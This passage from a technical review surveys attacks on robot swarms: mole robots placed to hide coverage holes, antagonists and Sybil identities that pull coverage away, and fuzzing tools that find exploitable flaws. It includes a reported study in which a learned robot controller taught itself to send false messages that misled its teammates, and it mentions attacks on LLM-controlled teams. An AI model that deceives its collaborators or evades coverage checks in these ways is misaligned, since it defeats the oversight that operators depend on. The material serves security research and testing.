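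Deception could be easier if robots announce their own ranges. In the version of Huang and Tseng's test for unequal radii, a sensor covers the entire rim of another's disc if its radius is greater than the other's radius plus the distance between them. A mole 20 m from a citizen with a 30 m radius could therefore appear to cover the citizen's entire rim by claiming a radius of more than 50 m, which would otherwise take three moles. Assuming equal radii prevents this particular lie.

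The attacker also doesn't need to know the sensing radius exactly. If it guesses too low, it will bring the corners of the cells closer to the citizens than necessary, but the corners will still pass. If it guesses too high, some corners may remain out of range. An unsure attacker can therefore assume a short radius, though it may use more moles than it has to.

The same kind of margin allows for errors in position. The triangle's corners are 20 m from the lone citizen and the limit is 30 m, so misplacing a mole by a metre or two makes no difference. The ring of 24 has a margin of only 1.6 m, so it needs more precise tracking.

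Zhang and colleagues recommend that citizens whose positions may be wrong by up to δ run the gap test with a radius of r − δ, which makes them more likely to raise an alarm. This has little effect against moles. If citizens with a 30 m range run the test with a radius of 25 m, a mole with r_min = 10 m can still close 133 degrees, down from 141.

Radio range matters more than Sanghvi and colleagues suggest. They judge each citizen by its true Voronoi cell, but a citizen whose radio reaches only r may not hear from every mole that shapes the cell. In the ring of 24, the nearest mole is 37 m away from 16 citizens. With 30 m radios, these citizens would not receive its position and would continue to report a hole. The attacker would need more moles, closer to the citizens. A swarm needs longer-range radios to avoid false alarms, but those radios also let the attacker predict the results of the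 test.

Zhang and colleagues note that their results also extend to three dimensions, where each bisector is a plane. Enclosing a lone citizen takes at least four planes, and so at least four moles. Four are enough if r_min is at most r/3, and larger bodies require more. For a swarm that stays at one height, Sanghvi and colleagues point out that the third dimension helps the attacker, since moles can drop in from above or surface from under water.

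In the paper the plane is also unbounded, so the outer edge of the swarm counts as the edge of a hole and the attacker has to line it with moles. *Distributed Harmonic-Covariance Feedback for Hole Closure in Planar Robot Swarms* (2026) defines holes more narrowly, as uncovered regions that sensing discs enclose. Under that definition, or if the citizens know where the area ends, the attacker can ignore the outer edge and needs fewer moles.

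Movement makes the attacker's task harder. The paper's calculation applies to the swarm at a single moment, but a working swarm keeps changing shape, and a hole may open before any mole is near it. The citizens at its edge would then report it or start to close it. Sanghvi's master's thesis, from later in 2017, adds rules for controlling the moles as the swarm moves. If the attacker falls behind, alarms will come and go, and an owner could easily mistake them for normal adjustment.

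The attack works only if the citizens accept the moles as neighbours. If a citizen leaves a mole out of its neighbour list, the bisector disappears and the uncovered corner returns. In the ring of 24, a single citizen that ignored the mole in front of it would set off the alarm. Sanghvi and colleagues assume that the citizens accept the moles. Keys alone would not prevent citizens from accepting moles, because the moles could be captured members with valid keys, like the hostile sensors in the barrier that Bartolini and colleagues describe.

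The attack also depends on nobody checking the ground assigned to the moles. A mole is at the edge of a hole but doesn't report it, and any robot or base station with the positions of the mole and its neighbours could detect this. To pass such a check without lying about positions, the attacker would have to add moles until their sensing discs filled the hole on the map, which would take as many robots as covering the hole properly. Even then, no honest robot would be watching the ground, and the owner could discover this only by testing what the moles observe, for instance by sending a vehicle through the area and waiting for a report.

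## How many inserted robots it takes to hide the gaps

The smallest number of moles that hides every coverage hole measures how exposed a formation is. This number is meaningful only alongside how much ground the moles hide, because a formation with no holes needs no moles.

Hiding the hole in the ring of 24 citizens takes at least eight moles. A citizen passes the gap test exactly when other robots' sensing discs cover the whole rim of its own disc, so the moles' discs must cover every exposed stretch of rim. In the ring, these stretches form the edge of the hole, which is roughly a circle with a 70 m radius. A disc with a 30 m radius can cover just under 51 degrees of that circle, so seven moles would leave a small part of it exposed.

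The eight moles hide about 15,700 m² that no honest robot watches, or nearly 2,000 m² each. Nine honest robots could cover the same hole, with eight around the edge and one in the middle, so hiding it takes only one robot fewer than covering it. The difference grows with the size of the hole, because moles only have to line the edge while honest robots have to fill the area. A round hole 600 m across would take about 32 moles to hide and at least 120 honest robots to cover. One large hole also takes fewer moles to hide than several small ones with the same total area, because the small ones have a longer combined edge.

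Irregular formations have no such simple answer, so Sanghvi and colleagues compare five methods that search for a good set of positions. Any plan these methods find gives an upper limit on the number of moles needed, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

### Five ways to place the moles

All five methods add moles one at a time until every citizen passes the gap test. They differ in how they choose the next position.

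Random scatter picks random spots for moles within r of a boundary robot, avoiding any where bodies would overlap. Once every citizen passes, it removes moles one by one as long as the citizens still pass. Every mole left in the final plan is needed, though a different arrangement could use fewer.

The protrusion grid search checks every protrusion angle of every boundary robot. For each angle, it lists lines that would cut off the protrusion, varying them in steps of 2 degrees. Each line gives one possible position for a mole. The search places a mole at the position that closes the largest total angle across all the citizens, then repeats the process. If an angle is too wide for one mole to close, it looks for a position that leaves an opening one more mole can close.

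The randomized grid search saves time by choosing one boundary robot at random and treating all its protrusions as a single angle. If a neighbour stands between two protrusions, the best spot for the mole may already be taken. The method then puts a mole at a random free spot near the robot and continues.

Arc cover marks points along the exposed rims at 1-degree intervals, about half a metre apart when r is 30 m. It places each new mole where its disc covers the most uncovered points, but the disc must also include a chosen point at the edge of the previous mole's disc. This forced overlap makes the moles follow one another along the edge of the hole and prevents slivers of exposed rim between marked points. Greedy arc cover drops the forced overlap and places each mole wherever in the formation it covers the most points.

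| Method | Does it find a plan? | Speed | Moles used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | Almost certainly, given enough time | Fast | Most |
| Protrusion grid search | Yes, if its grid is fine enough | Moderate | Medium |
| Randomized grid search | No guarantee | Fast | Medium |
| Arc cover | Yes, if its grid is fine enough | Slow | Fewest |
| Greedy arc cover | Yes, if its grid is fine enough | Very slow | Second most |

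### Set cover and the greedy bound

Once the points are marked and the candidate spots are listed, placing moles is a set-cover problem. Each spot corresponds to the set of points that a mole there would cover, and the attacker wants the fewest sets that together include every point. The spots can't be chosen independently, because the best spot for one part of the rim may leave points elsewhere that are hard to cover with few moles. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 spots out of 1,000.

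Set cover is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving every case would also lead to polynomial-time methods for a huge class of other problems that have no known ones. *On the Discrete Unit Disk Cover Problem*, which Sanghvi and colleagues cite, describes the version with discs of equal size as NP-hard too.

This doesn't prove that placing moles is hard. The marked points all lie on the rims of citizens' discs, and special cases of a hard problem can be easy. For example, *An Improved Line-Separable Algorithm for Discrete Unit Disk Cover* gives a fast exact method for cases where a straight line separates the points from the centres of the discs. A proof for moles would have to show that any disc-cover problem can be turned into a formation with holes, and Sanghvi and colleagues don't give one. Even a proof of NP-hardness would do little to protect a swarm, because NP-hardness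 concerns the worst cases of an exact problem and an attacker needs only a good plan for one formation.

The greedy method does have a proven limit on how far it can be from the minimum:

|Q_g| ≤ H(d) · |Q_opt|, where H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d ≤ 1 + ln d

Q_g is the greedy set of moles, Q_opt is the smallest possible set, and d is the largest number of points that one mole can cover. *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms* (Young, 2008) gives a short proof. Each mole that the greedy method places has a weight of 1, split equally among the points it newly covers. While i points of a mole in Q_opt remain uncovered, the greedy method could choose that mole and cover i new points. Whatever it chooses covers at least as many, so each point covered at that step gets a weight of at most 1/i. The points of each mole in Q_opt therefore get at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d in total, and adding up over Q_opt gives the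 bound.

Sanghvi and colleagues print the limit as ln d, which is too small. If each mole can cover only one point, d is 1 and ln d is 0, so the greedy method would need no moles. At d = 2 the limit would be 0.69, so the greedy method would need fewer moles than the minimum. They credit the result to Chvátal's *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem* (1979), whose abstract says that the ratio grows at most logarithmically. H(d) fits that description, but it isn't equal to ln d. Young credits Johnson, Lovász and Stein with the version for equal weights, which is enough here because the moles are identical, and Chvátal with the extension to unequal weights.

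Even the correct bound is loose. With r = 30 m and r_min = 1 m, one mole can cover about 176 marked points on a single citizen's rim, and H(176) is about 5.75. The greedy method could therefore use almost six times as many moles as necessary and still satisfy the bound. Marking the points ten times as densely would add about 2.3 to H, even though the formation would be the same.

The proof also assumes that the best remaining spot is always available. In the mole problem, each mole's body blocks nearby spots, so with r_min = 14 m no other mole can be placed within 28 m. The algorithm as printed also puts some points at the edge of each mole's disc back on the list of points to cover. The set-cover proof allows for neither complication, so the bound strictly applies to a simpler problem than the one the greedy method solves.

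Methods that use the geometry of the discs offer other guarantees. *Unit Disk Cover Problem* (Acharyya, Manjanna and Das, 2012) describes a method for equal discs that uses at most slightly more than nine times the minimum number, however many points there are. The greedy bound is tighter until one mole can cover about 4,500 points. The paper also mentions a method that can get as close to the minimum as desired, but even to guarantee three times the minimum, its number of steps grows with the 65th power of the number of candidate discs.

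A simpler test gives a lower bound on the number of moles an attacker needs. The defender marks points on the exposed rims that are all more than 2r apart. No mole can be within r of two of them, so each point needs its own mole. In the ring of 24, seven such points fit around the hole, one fewer than the true minimum number of moles. The test works for any body size, as long as each mole reports only its true position.

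### What the simulations found

Sanghvi and colleagues tested the methods on formations of 10 to 100 citizens, in steps of ten, with ten formations of each size. The sensing radius was always 30, and the body radius was 14, 10, 6, 3 or 1. That made 500 trials for each method. They ran the randomized methods ten times per trial and averaged the results.

Arc cover used the fewest moles at every body radius. With r_min = 1 and about 54 boundary robots, it saved about 21 moles on average compared with random scatter. The two grid searches nearly tied for second, even though one considers every boundary robot before each move and the other picks one at random. Greedy arc cover, the only method with a proven bound, saved the fewest moles of the four and was the slowest.

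Greedy placement does badly because it ignores the order of the points along the edge. Suppose 60 marked points surround a hole and each mole can cover ten in a row, so six moles are enough. The greedy method only requires each new mole to cover as many new points as possible, so it may place five moles with two uncovered points between neighbors. Each of the five covers ten new points, the maximum, but each two-point gap then needs its own mole, which brings the total to ten. If each new mole must overlap the previous one by one point, seven moles complete the circle.

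The grid searches also avoid most of these leftovers, by looking for positions that close whole protrusion angles, so they rarely leave a narrow strip of rim for a later mole. Arc cover is also faster than its greedy version, because after each mole it checks only the spots within r of the overlap point.

The results rank the methods, but the paper reports only savings over random scatter, not the total number of moles, so it is impossible to say whether 21 fewer moles is a reduction of a third or a tenth. The paper also doesn't compare any method with the true minimum or explain how the researchers generated the formations, which matters because the number of moles depends on the shape of the holes. The plans include moles along the swarm's outer edge, which an attacker could leave out if the citizens knew the area's borders.

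The savings also changed with body size in a way the paper doesn't explain. They shrank as r_min decreased from 14 to 10, then grew as it decreased from 6 to 1, so a designer can't assume that careful placement becomes steadily more or less valuable as robots get smaller.

### Whether an attacker could keep up with a moving swarm

Each trial used a single snapshot of a swarm, with every citizen's position known exactly. Sanghvi and colleagues argue that random scatter and the two grid searches are fast enough to update the moles' positions in near-real time, with run times "within hundreds of milliseconds". But in their own measurements, random scatter, the fastest method, took 0.05 to 2.3 seconds, and the randomized grid search took up to a few seconds. Arc cover took just under two minutes in the hardest case.

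A few seconds of planning may be fast enough for a slow swarm, but not for every formation. In the ring of 24, with its margin of 1.6 m, a plan that takes 2.3 seconds to compute may be out of date by the time it is ready if citizens move relative to one another at 1 m/s. In two minutes, a robot at that speed travels 120 m, four times its sensing radius. Arc cover as tested therefore suits stationary sensors, or an attacker with few moles and plenty of time. The timings come from a 2017 computer with two ten-core processors, and newer hardware or better code would shorten them.

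Travel is probably the harder problem. The run times don't include the time moles take to reach their positions, and none of the methods tries to keep new positions close to the old ones. The three methods that involve chance can give quite different plans for almost identical formations, so moles that followed every update might spend most of their time moving. While they moved, the citizens would find the holes. An attacker would do better to adjust an existing plan than to compute a new one each time, even if the adjusted plan needed a few more moles.

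Sanghvi's master's thesis presents rules for controlling moles in a dynamic scenario, but the abstract doesn't include how well the rules worked or how many extra moles they required.

All of the 2017 simulations also used undefended swarms, and Sanghvi and colleagues left defences to future work. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since, with defences or with physical robots.

Later research has mostly studied hostile robots that disrupt coverage openly. *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (2020) simulates a swarm that circles a target, and finds that hostile robots can usually open sizeable gaps in the circle. A denser swarm would reduce the risk, but its robots might collide more often. *Data-Based Detection of Antagonistic Agents in a Robot Swarm* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2026) considers several hostile robots in a swarm that guards a moving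 herd against poachers. This is closer to the conditions a mole would face, with a changing area and more than one attacker, but the paper's method is meant to detect robots that move abnormally, and the paper doesn't cite the mole experiment.

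## How hostile robots and false reports pull coverage away

Moles hide the gaps around honest robots without making the robots move. Other attacks make honest robots move so that a place the attacker cares about loses coverage. A hostile robot can do this by occupying ground, and false reports can do it by indicating demand where there is none or by making robots treat unvisited ground as finished.

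### Taking a region by standing in it

A hostile robot can pull coverage away by exploiting only the rule that robots spread apart. Under Lloyd's algorithm, three honest robots on a line from 0 to 1 come to rest at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and each covers a third of the line. Suppose the right-hand robot is hostile and parks at 0.6, while the other two, at x₁ and x₂, keep moving to the midpoints of their cells. The left robot rests when x₂ = 3x₁. The middle robot's cell now ends halfway between it and 0.6, so it rests when 2x₂ = x₁ + 0.6. The two robots therefore stop at x₁ = 0.12 and x₂ = 0.36. The hostile robot's cell runs from 0.48 to 1, which gives it 52% of the line instead of a third.

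If the honest robots start from their normal resting places, both are within 0.015 of their new ones after only five rounds. An antagonist at position a, to the right of the others, ends up with 1 − 0.8a of the line, so it takes more of the line by moving toward them. At a = 0.5, it would hold 60%.

This does more harm than losing a robot. Designers of coverage swarms plan for losses, usually with the goal stated in *On Enhancing Structural Resilience of Multirobot Coverage Control with Bearing Rigidity* (2025), that the remaining robots reorganize and finish the task. On the line, losing the right-hand robot raises the coverage cost from 0.009 to 0.021 once the other two have spread out. With the antagonist at 0.6, the cost counting only the honest robots is 0.089, because neither of them goes beyond 0.36.

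A jammed wheel could produce the same layout. An honest robot stuck at 0.6 pushes the others back just as far, but it still watches its cell, so the coverage cost is only 0.024. In both cases an operator would see all messages arriving and a swarm that has settled normally, except that one robot is at 0.6 when the middle of its cell is at 0.74. However, an antagonist stops where it has something to gain, while a breakdown can happen anywhere. An antagonist can also still move, so ordering the robot to drive elsewhere may help to tell the two apart.

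### Speed against concealment

Wenger and colleagues study antagonists in a surveillance swarm, where each robot is responsible for watching its own cell. An antagonist that controls a region can keep the other robots from finding illicit activity there. The researchers program five strategies, which differ in how the antagonist reaches its region.

The brute force robot drives straight to its region. The sneaky robot behaves normally until it is close to the position an honest robot would take, then moves toward its region in small steps. Honest robots also take small steps as they approach their final positions, so the movement looks similar. The disadvantage is that the sneaky robot starts toward its region late.

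The two Weibull robots, named after a probability distribution, follow Lloyd's algorithm with a biased map. An honest robot in this swarm gives every point of its cell the same weight. A Weibull robot gives a point at distance D from its target the weight

1.1 − exp(−((R² − D²)/λ)ᵏ) if D ≤ R, and 0.1 otherwise

The bias extends a distance R from the target, and λ and k control how it changes with distance. Points near the target can count up to 11 times as much as points beyond R, which shifts the weighted centre of the cell toward the target. One version has more aggressive settings than the other.

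Suppose the right-hand robot on the line starts at 5/6 and counts points within 0.1 of its target, 0.6, eleven times as heavily as the rest. (This replaces the smooth curve with two fixed weights.) Its first step takes it to about 0.76, and it comes to rest at 0.63 with 49% of the line, almost as much as the robot that parked at 0.6, without ever leaving its own cell. But if its cell lies entirely beyond R, all the weights are equal and the robot behaves honestly. Honest neighbours can therefore defeat the attack by pushing a Weibull robot out of reach of its target.

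The spoofing robot drives straight to its region while it broadcasts the positions of an honest robot. Once it arrives, it reports its true position.

| Strategy | Progress toward the region | What the reported positions show |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Fast | Steps that ignore the centre of the cell |
| Sneaky | Late start, then slow | Small steps in the wrong direction |
| Aggressive Weibull | Moderate, can fail | A clear lean toward one place |
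| Weibull | Slower, can fail | A slight lean toward one place |
| Spoofing | Fast | Normal movement, then one jump |

The jump in reported position may reveal the spoofing robot. The robots in these experiments drive at up to 0.4 m/s and report every three seconds, so they can't move several metres between reports. In a small area, though, the jump can be short enough to pass as real. Until the spoofing is detected, the other robots leave a cell to a robot that isn't there.

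The remaining strategies depend on truthful position messages. If an antagonist's messages were lost or false, the honest robots would cover its region themselves instead of retreating from it. Even the spoofing robot must switch to reporting its true position to hold its target. Verifying every reported position would therefore expose the spoofing robot, but would only confirm what the other four report.

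On the line, an antagonist can't hold extra ground and also rest at the midpoint of its cell, because the robots can all be at their midpoints only when each covers a third of the line. In two dimensions there may be several such layouts, one of which may suit the attacker. In one of Wenger and colleagues' simulated runs, a Weibull robot started in a favourable position and kept its target with almost normal movements, so an operator would have had little to notice. The paper measures how well a detector catches each strategy, not how much ground each one takes, so it doesn't show which is most dangerous to an undefended swarm.

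### Intruders that lead the swarm around

An attacker outside the swarm can also draw robots after it if they move toward whatever they are watching. *Game-Theoretic Area Coverage Control with Cooperative-Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Zheng, Pirani and Spinello, 2026) models this as a zero-sum game. Each intruder adds a bell-shaped peak to the importance map at its own position. The honest robots follow Lloyd's algorithm to reduce the coverage cost, while the intruders move in whichever direction raises it.

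The outcome depends on the ratio of the honest robots' response speed to the hostile robots'. If the honest robots respond fast enough, all the robots settle into a fixed formation. In the simplest case, with one honest robot and one intruder on a line, a ratio below a critical value leads to a chase that repeats forever. Simulations with larger groups are consistent with this. The paper's formula for the critical ratio depends on both sides' current positions, so it doesn't give a designer one safe speed for all situations. It also assumes that every robot has correct, up-to-date information about all the others, which favours the defenders.

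During a chase, an operator would see robots circulating and draining their batteries without coming to rest. A badly tuned controller can also cause oscillations, but these should continue after the intruders leave.

### Invented users

Some swarms position themselves around users, for example to provide radio coverage. Each user reports a location, and the robots, called servers, treat each reported location as a peak in the importance map. In a Sybil attack, one hostile user reports many locations under different names.

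Suppose one server has four real users on a line, with a mean position of 2. For squared distance the best place for the server is the mean, so it stands at 2. The attacker then invents twelve users at 10:

(4 × 2 + 12 × 10) / 16 = 8

The server moves from 2 to 8, three-quarters of the way to the false users, because they make up three-quarters of the users it counts. The mean squared distance to the real users rises by 6² = 36, however those users are spread out. The attacker could move the server just as far with four false users placed at 14, so limiting the number of identities gives little protection without also limiting where they can be.

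Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, tried the attack on real robots. Two quadrotors acted as servers in an 8 by 10 m room, with three client robots at random positions. One hostile client invented six users by changing the address field in its Wi-Fi packets. The unprotected servers' maximum distance from where they would have gone without the false users averaged 3.77 m over 12 runs. In a related test with a delivery drone that returned to its depot after each visit, false customers lengthened the route from about 11 m to 42 m.

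Every identity has to report a position, so the invented users also need invented locations. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) therefore describes the attack on coverage as a combination of a Sybil attack and location spoofing.

To an operator, the attack looks like a surge in demand. The servers gather around a crowded spot, as they should, and the number of connected users goes up. A radio fault is an unlikely cause, since faults usually make users disappear rather than add a dozen new ones with consistent positions. But a real crowd could produce the same map, so the operator needs evidence from outside the reports, such as a camera image of the spot or complaints from users elsewhere. The servers can also compare the directions the radio signals come from.

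### Invented teammates

An attacker can attract robots to a place by inventing a user there, or keep them away by inventing a robot, because the real robots leave the area around it for the invented one to cover. Six honest robots on the line from 0 to 1 would settle at 1/12, 3/12, 5/12, 7/12, 9/12 and 11/12. If only three are real and the attacker invents the three on the right, the real ones still settle at the first three positions, leaving the right half of the line empty. Every reported position is at the midpoint of its cell, so the operator doesn't have the clue that a lone antagonist leaves.

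Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, simulated false teammates among eight drones exploring a building. Exploration is simpler than lasting coverage because the drones only have to see each place once. Each drone announces which frontier, or edge of the mapped space, it is heading for, and the others avoid frontiers within 6 m of it for 15 seconds. The drones also share their maps. One compromised drone invents teammates that claim frontiers and send false scans, so the real drones stay away from some places and mark others as explored or walled off.

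Without an attacker, the team explored 99.8% of the space. With eight fake drones sending random scans, it explored 75.1% on average. Under this attack, the team missed 45% of the space in offices and 35% in tunnels, but only 12% in warehouses and 8% in forests. Offices and tunnels have few openings, and a fake drone can keep the real ones out of the whole area behind an opening. A more deliberate attacker placed fake drones at the most valuable openings and reported a wall about a metre beyond each. Four of these fake drones reduced exploration of three-storey buildings to 82.3% on average, and to 34.6% in the worst case.

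Here too, hiding the attack made it less effective. When the eight invented drones claimed only positions that no real drone could see at that moment, the team still explored 91.4% of the space. Adding real drones also reduced the damage. With four invented drones that joined gradually and reported plausible rooms, a team of four explored 86.0% of the space and a team of sixteen explored 98.6%. The larger team had enough drones to reach the claimed places anyway.

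An operator would see nothing unusual at first, because attacked teams explored almost as fast as honest ones, but they stopped early. In one office mission, the team finished after 233 seconds with 72% of the office explored and false walls on its map. No drone had crashed and no message had gone missing. Counting the drones on the network wouldn't reveal the attack in an open swarm, where nobody knows how many to expect. A faulty sensor can also put false walls on the map, but they would normally come from one drone. In this attack, several identities supply false map data at once, and some attackers make each identity's scans consistent with one another.

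### Misleading a learned controller

Some robot teams use controllers trained by machine learning instead of geometric rules. The robots learn how to move and what to send each other, often as lists of numbers that people can't read. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can learn to lie over such a channel without being instructed to.

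Blumenkamp and Prorok simulated six robots on a grid of 24 by 24 squares. Each robot earned a point for moving to a square that no robot had covered. The robots first trained as a team, each rewarded for actions that helped the others. The researchers then replaced one robot with a self-interested one, which learned only to increase its own points while the others did no further training. In a second task, a wall with a single opening divided the grid, and only squares in the right half earned points. The table gives the average points per robot.

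| Task | Group | Full cooperation | One selfish robot, silent | One selfish robot, sending messages | After the others retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | Cooperative robots | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Whole grid | Selfish robot | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Right half | Cooperative robots | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Right half | Selfish robot | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |

Messages raised the selfish robot's score by 128% on the whole grid and by 229% in the right half. To find out why, the researchers trained a second network to translate the messages back into coverage maps. The cooperative robots sent truthful messages, but the selfish robot sent false ones that distorted the others' estimates of which ground was already covered. The selfish robot then collected the points for the squares the others skipped.

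The lies mainly changed which robots covered the ground. On the whole grid, the six robots earned a total of about 403 points with full cooperation, 339 with a silent selfish robot and 332 with a lying one. In the right half, the totals were 317, 265 and 265. An operator who tracked only the total would see a drop of about a sixth whether the selfish robot was silent or lying, and would miss that the lying robot was doing about a third of the work. For a surveillance swarm, that is more dangerous than the lower total, because the attacker would be the only robot to visit much of the area.

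Losing communication harms the other robots less than having a teammate that sends false messages. When none of the six robots could communicate, they earned 63.2 points each on the whole grid and 38.9 in the right half, more than the other robots earned when one sent false messages. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) gives a reason that applies to controllers with a memory: a lost message only withholds information, while a manipulated one misleads the receiver and distorts how it interprets later messages.

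The cooperative robots recovered most of their losses when they continued training alongside the lying robot, whose score then fell below that of a silent selfish robot. This is encouraging for a designer who can reproduce the attack before deployment, but a real attacker could also retrain, and the experiment did not test that. The selfish robot also did not learn to lie when a wall kept it in its own half of the grid, where it had no competition for squares. That result is weak evidence about deliberate attackers, which may want to damage coverage even when they gain no territory from it.

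The selfish robot needed 40 million training steps with the team's own controllers, but later attacks need less. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) assumes an attacker that has access only to what the robots observe, or no access at all. The attacker disturbs the robots' observations so that they perceive their surroundings inconsistently and fail to cooperate. The attacks worked in tests across 22 simulated environments.

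*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker that alters genuine messages on their way to a single robot. The attacker calculates how strongly each incoming message affects the robot's decision, then changes the most influential ones at the most sensitive moments. These methods made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios tested, which involved navigation, pursuit and traffic. The attacker needs complete knowledge of the controllers, so the results describe a worst case. But an operator would have less evidence than with a robot that sends false reports, because the message was genuine when sent and the sender's record of it is correct. Comparing what one robot sent with what the other received would reveal the change. A weak radio link can also corrupt messages, but it wouldn't consistently corrupt the most influential ones.

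Large language models now control some robot teams, whose robots can coordinate in ordinary words. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) examines how an outsider who knows only roughly which robots talk to each other could attack a team through these conversations. The paper leaves tests on larger teams of real robots to future work. An operator can read the messages, but may not be able to tell a false report in a normal format from a true one.

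## Testing a swarm's rules for exploitable flaws

People devised the mole and antagonist attacks by studying a swarm's rules. A developer can also have a computer search for attacks by simulating a mission thousands of times with a hostile robot that behaves differently each time. Software engineers call this fuzzing and use it widely on ordinary programs. *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Wei, Timmis and Alexander, 2017) points out that there is little evidence that all swarms deserve their reputation for being dependable, and little literature on how to test them.

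*SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuzzing tool of the same name for drone swarms. The tool simulates attack drones that know the swarm's mission and program but can't hack its members and never deliberately touch them, so they can affect the swarm only by making its members react. It found 42 distinct failures in four swarm algorithms after testing each for 24 hours. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42 failures and the repairs for 34 of them.

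### How the search works

A fuzzing tool needs a way to choose which tests to vary. For ordinary software, it usually measures code coverage, the share of a program's instructions or branches that a test runs. This doesn't help with a swarm, because its program repeats the same loop at every time step, so a few missions run nearly all of the code. Whether a flight is safe or ends in a crash depends on numerical values, such as the angle at which an object approaches. Comparing the drones' paths instead would make every run look new, because even two runs of the same test produce different paths.

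Jung and colleagues instead measure how much each nearby object influences each member's movement. They call this the degree of causal contribution, or DCC. The search goes as follows:

1. The tool picks a starting position for the attack drone and one of four strategies: pushing a member back, chasing it, flying between two members, or herding the swarm from outside.
2. It simulates the mission and saves the test if the mission fails.
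3. It reruns the mission with one object removed at a time, including the attack drone, each obstacle and each other member.
4. It works out each object's share of the influence on each member, throughout the mission.
5. If the pattern of shares is new, it changes the test slightly to explore similar situations. If the pattern resembles an earlier one, it changes the test a lot.

The share of object i is

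DCCᵢ = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

where Δᵢ is the distance between the member's positions with and without the object. Suppose a drone's position changes by 0.6 m without the attack drone, 0.3 m without an obstacle and 0.1 m without another member. The shares are then 60%, 30% and 10%. To decide what counts as new, the researchers ran one unchanged test 100 times for each algorithm and used the lowest similarity they saw as the threshold. Differences that arise by chance therefore rarely count as new behaviour.

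Removing objects one at a time can hide their joint effect. If two attack drones are each close enough to push a member aside, removing either one changes little, so both get a small share. Surplus moles would also go unnoticed, because after any one of them was removed, the rest would still close every citizen's cell. A tester can catch such cases by also rerunning the test with all the hostile robots removed at once.

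Without guidance, random testing found only 23 of the 42 failures in the same time. When the researchers confined the random search to the region the guided search had explored, it found 33. The failures it still missed depended on timing. For example, an attack drone had to arrive from a particular direction just as the swarm turned.

### A delivery that ends in a crash

In one test, four drones use an algorithm called Adaptive Swarm to carry an object on strings. The trip normally takes 189.4 simulated time steps. Jung and colleagues count the mission as failed if it takes more than 400 steps, or if a drone crashes into an obstacle or another drone.

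Each drone sets its direction by adding up forces that pull it toward the destination and push it away from nearby objects. The swarm can normally avoid a moving obstacle that crosses its route. In the failed mission, an attack drone flew between the leader and a follower. The leader's reaction to the attack drone, added to the pull of the destination, outweighed the push from the obstacle, so the leader flew into the obstacle.

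Suppose, for example, that the destination pulls the leader toward the obstacle with a force of 1 and the obstacle pushes back with a force of 2. The leader moves away from the obstacle. If the attack drone adds a push of 2 from behind, the net force becomes 1 toward the obstacle, and the leader moves toward it. The researchers reproduced the crash with real drones in their laboratory, and the whole swarm fell to the ground.

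They repaired this flaw by doubling the distance at which drones react to objects, from 0.15 to 0.3 m. But repairs can interfere with each other. In the same algorithm, a repair that made drones react more strongly to obstacles raised the number of missions stalled by a different flaw from 242 to 453. With all the repairs in place, some missions still stalled because one repair made drones wait for slow members while another made them avoid obstacles more actively. After the researchers halved two of the adjustments, another 24 hours of testing found no failures. Developers should therefore repeat the whole test after every repair.

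### Flaws in the search algorithms

The other three algorithms search an area, a task closer to coverage. SocraticSwarm divides the search into tasks that drones bid for. Sciadro sends out groups of drones to look for scattered targets. Pietro's algorithm searches buildings for people to rescue.

| Algorithm | Flaw | Failed runs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocraticSwarm | Drones avoid objects so sharply that they hit each other | 28 | Make detection less sensitive |
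| SocraticSwarm | The swarm waits forever for a crashed drone to finish its task | 119 | Take tasks back from crashed drones |
| SocraticSwarm | A blocked drone keeps its task too long | 586 | Shorten the deadline |
| SocraticSwarm | Drones with no tasks left wander off the map | 22 | Increase the incentive to stay |
| Sciadro | Drones choose poor random detours | 33 | Add more randomness |
| Sciadro | Drones react too late to objects | 254 | Make detection more sensitive |
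| Pietro's | Random values distort the choice of detour | 815 | Remove the random values |
| Pietro's | Drones don't check a detour for obstacles | 45 | Check before turning |
| Pietro's | Drones react too late to objects | 1,228 | Make detection more sensitive |

About 70% of these failed runs were delays or stalls, which a test that looked only for crashes would have missed. The rest were crashes. The two flaws most like a hidden coverage hole are SocraticSwarm's long deadline and its endless wait for crashed drones. In both, ground stays unsearched because the swarm has assigned it to a drone that isn't searching it. The repairs work against a drone that is blocked or has crashed, but probably not against a hostile member that falsely reports its task as finished.

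*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later tool, found a flaw in how Pietro's algorithm spreads drones out, which SwarmFlawFinder had not found. When some drones are already searching in one direction, the algorithm sends the others elsewhere. An attack drone that diverts one member can make several others change direction, until they hit obstacles or run out of time.

RSFuzz scores how far the swarm is from breaking rules about speed, acceleration, spacing, distance from obstacles and progress toward its goal. During the mission, it keeps moving the attack drone to whichever candidate position lowers the score most. SwarmFlawFinder keeps to one strategy for a whole mission, and its reruns take a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues calculate that one test with 15 drones, four other objects and 1,400 time steps needs 26,600 extra simulations. In 2,000 missions with Pietro's algorithm,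 RSFuzz caused 1,961 failures with a single attack drone, compared with 1,691 for Zhou and colleagues' reconstruction of SwarmFlawFinder.

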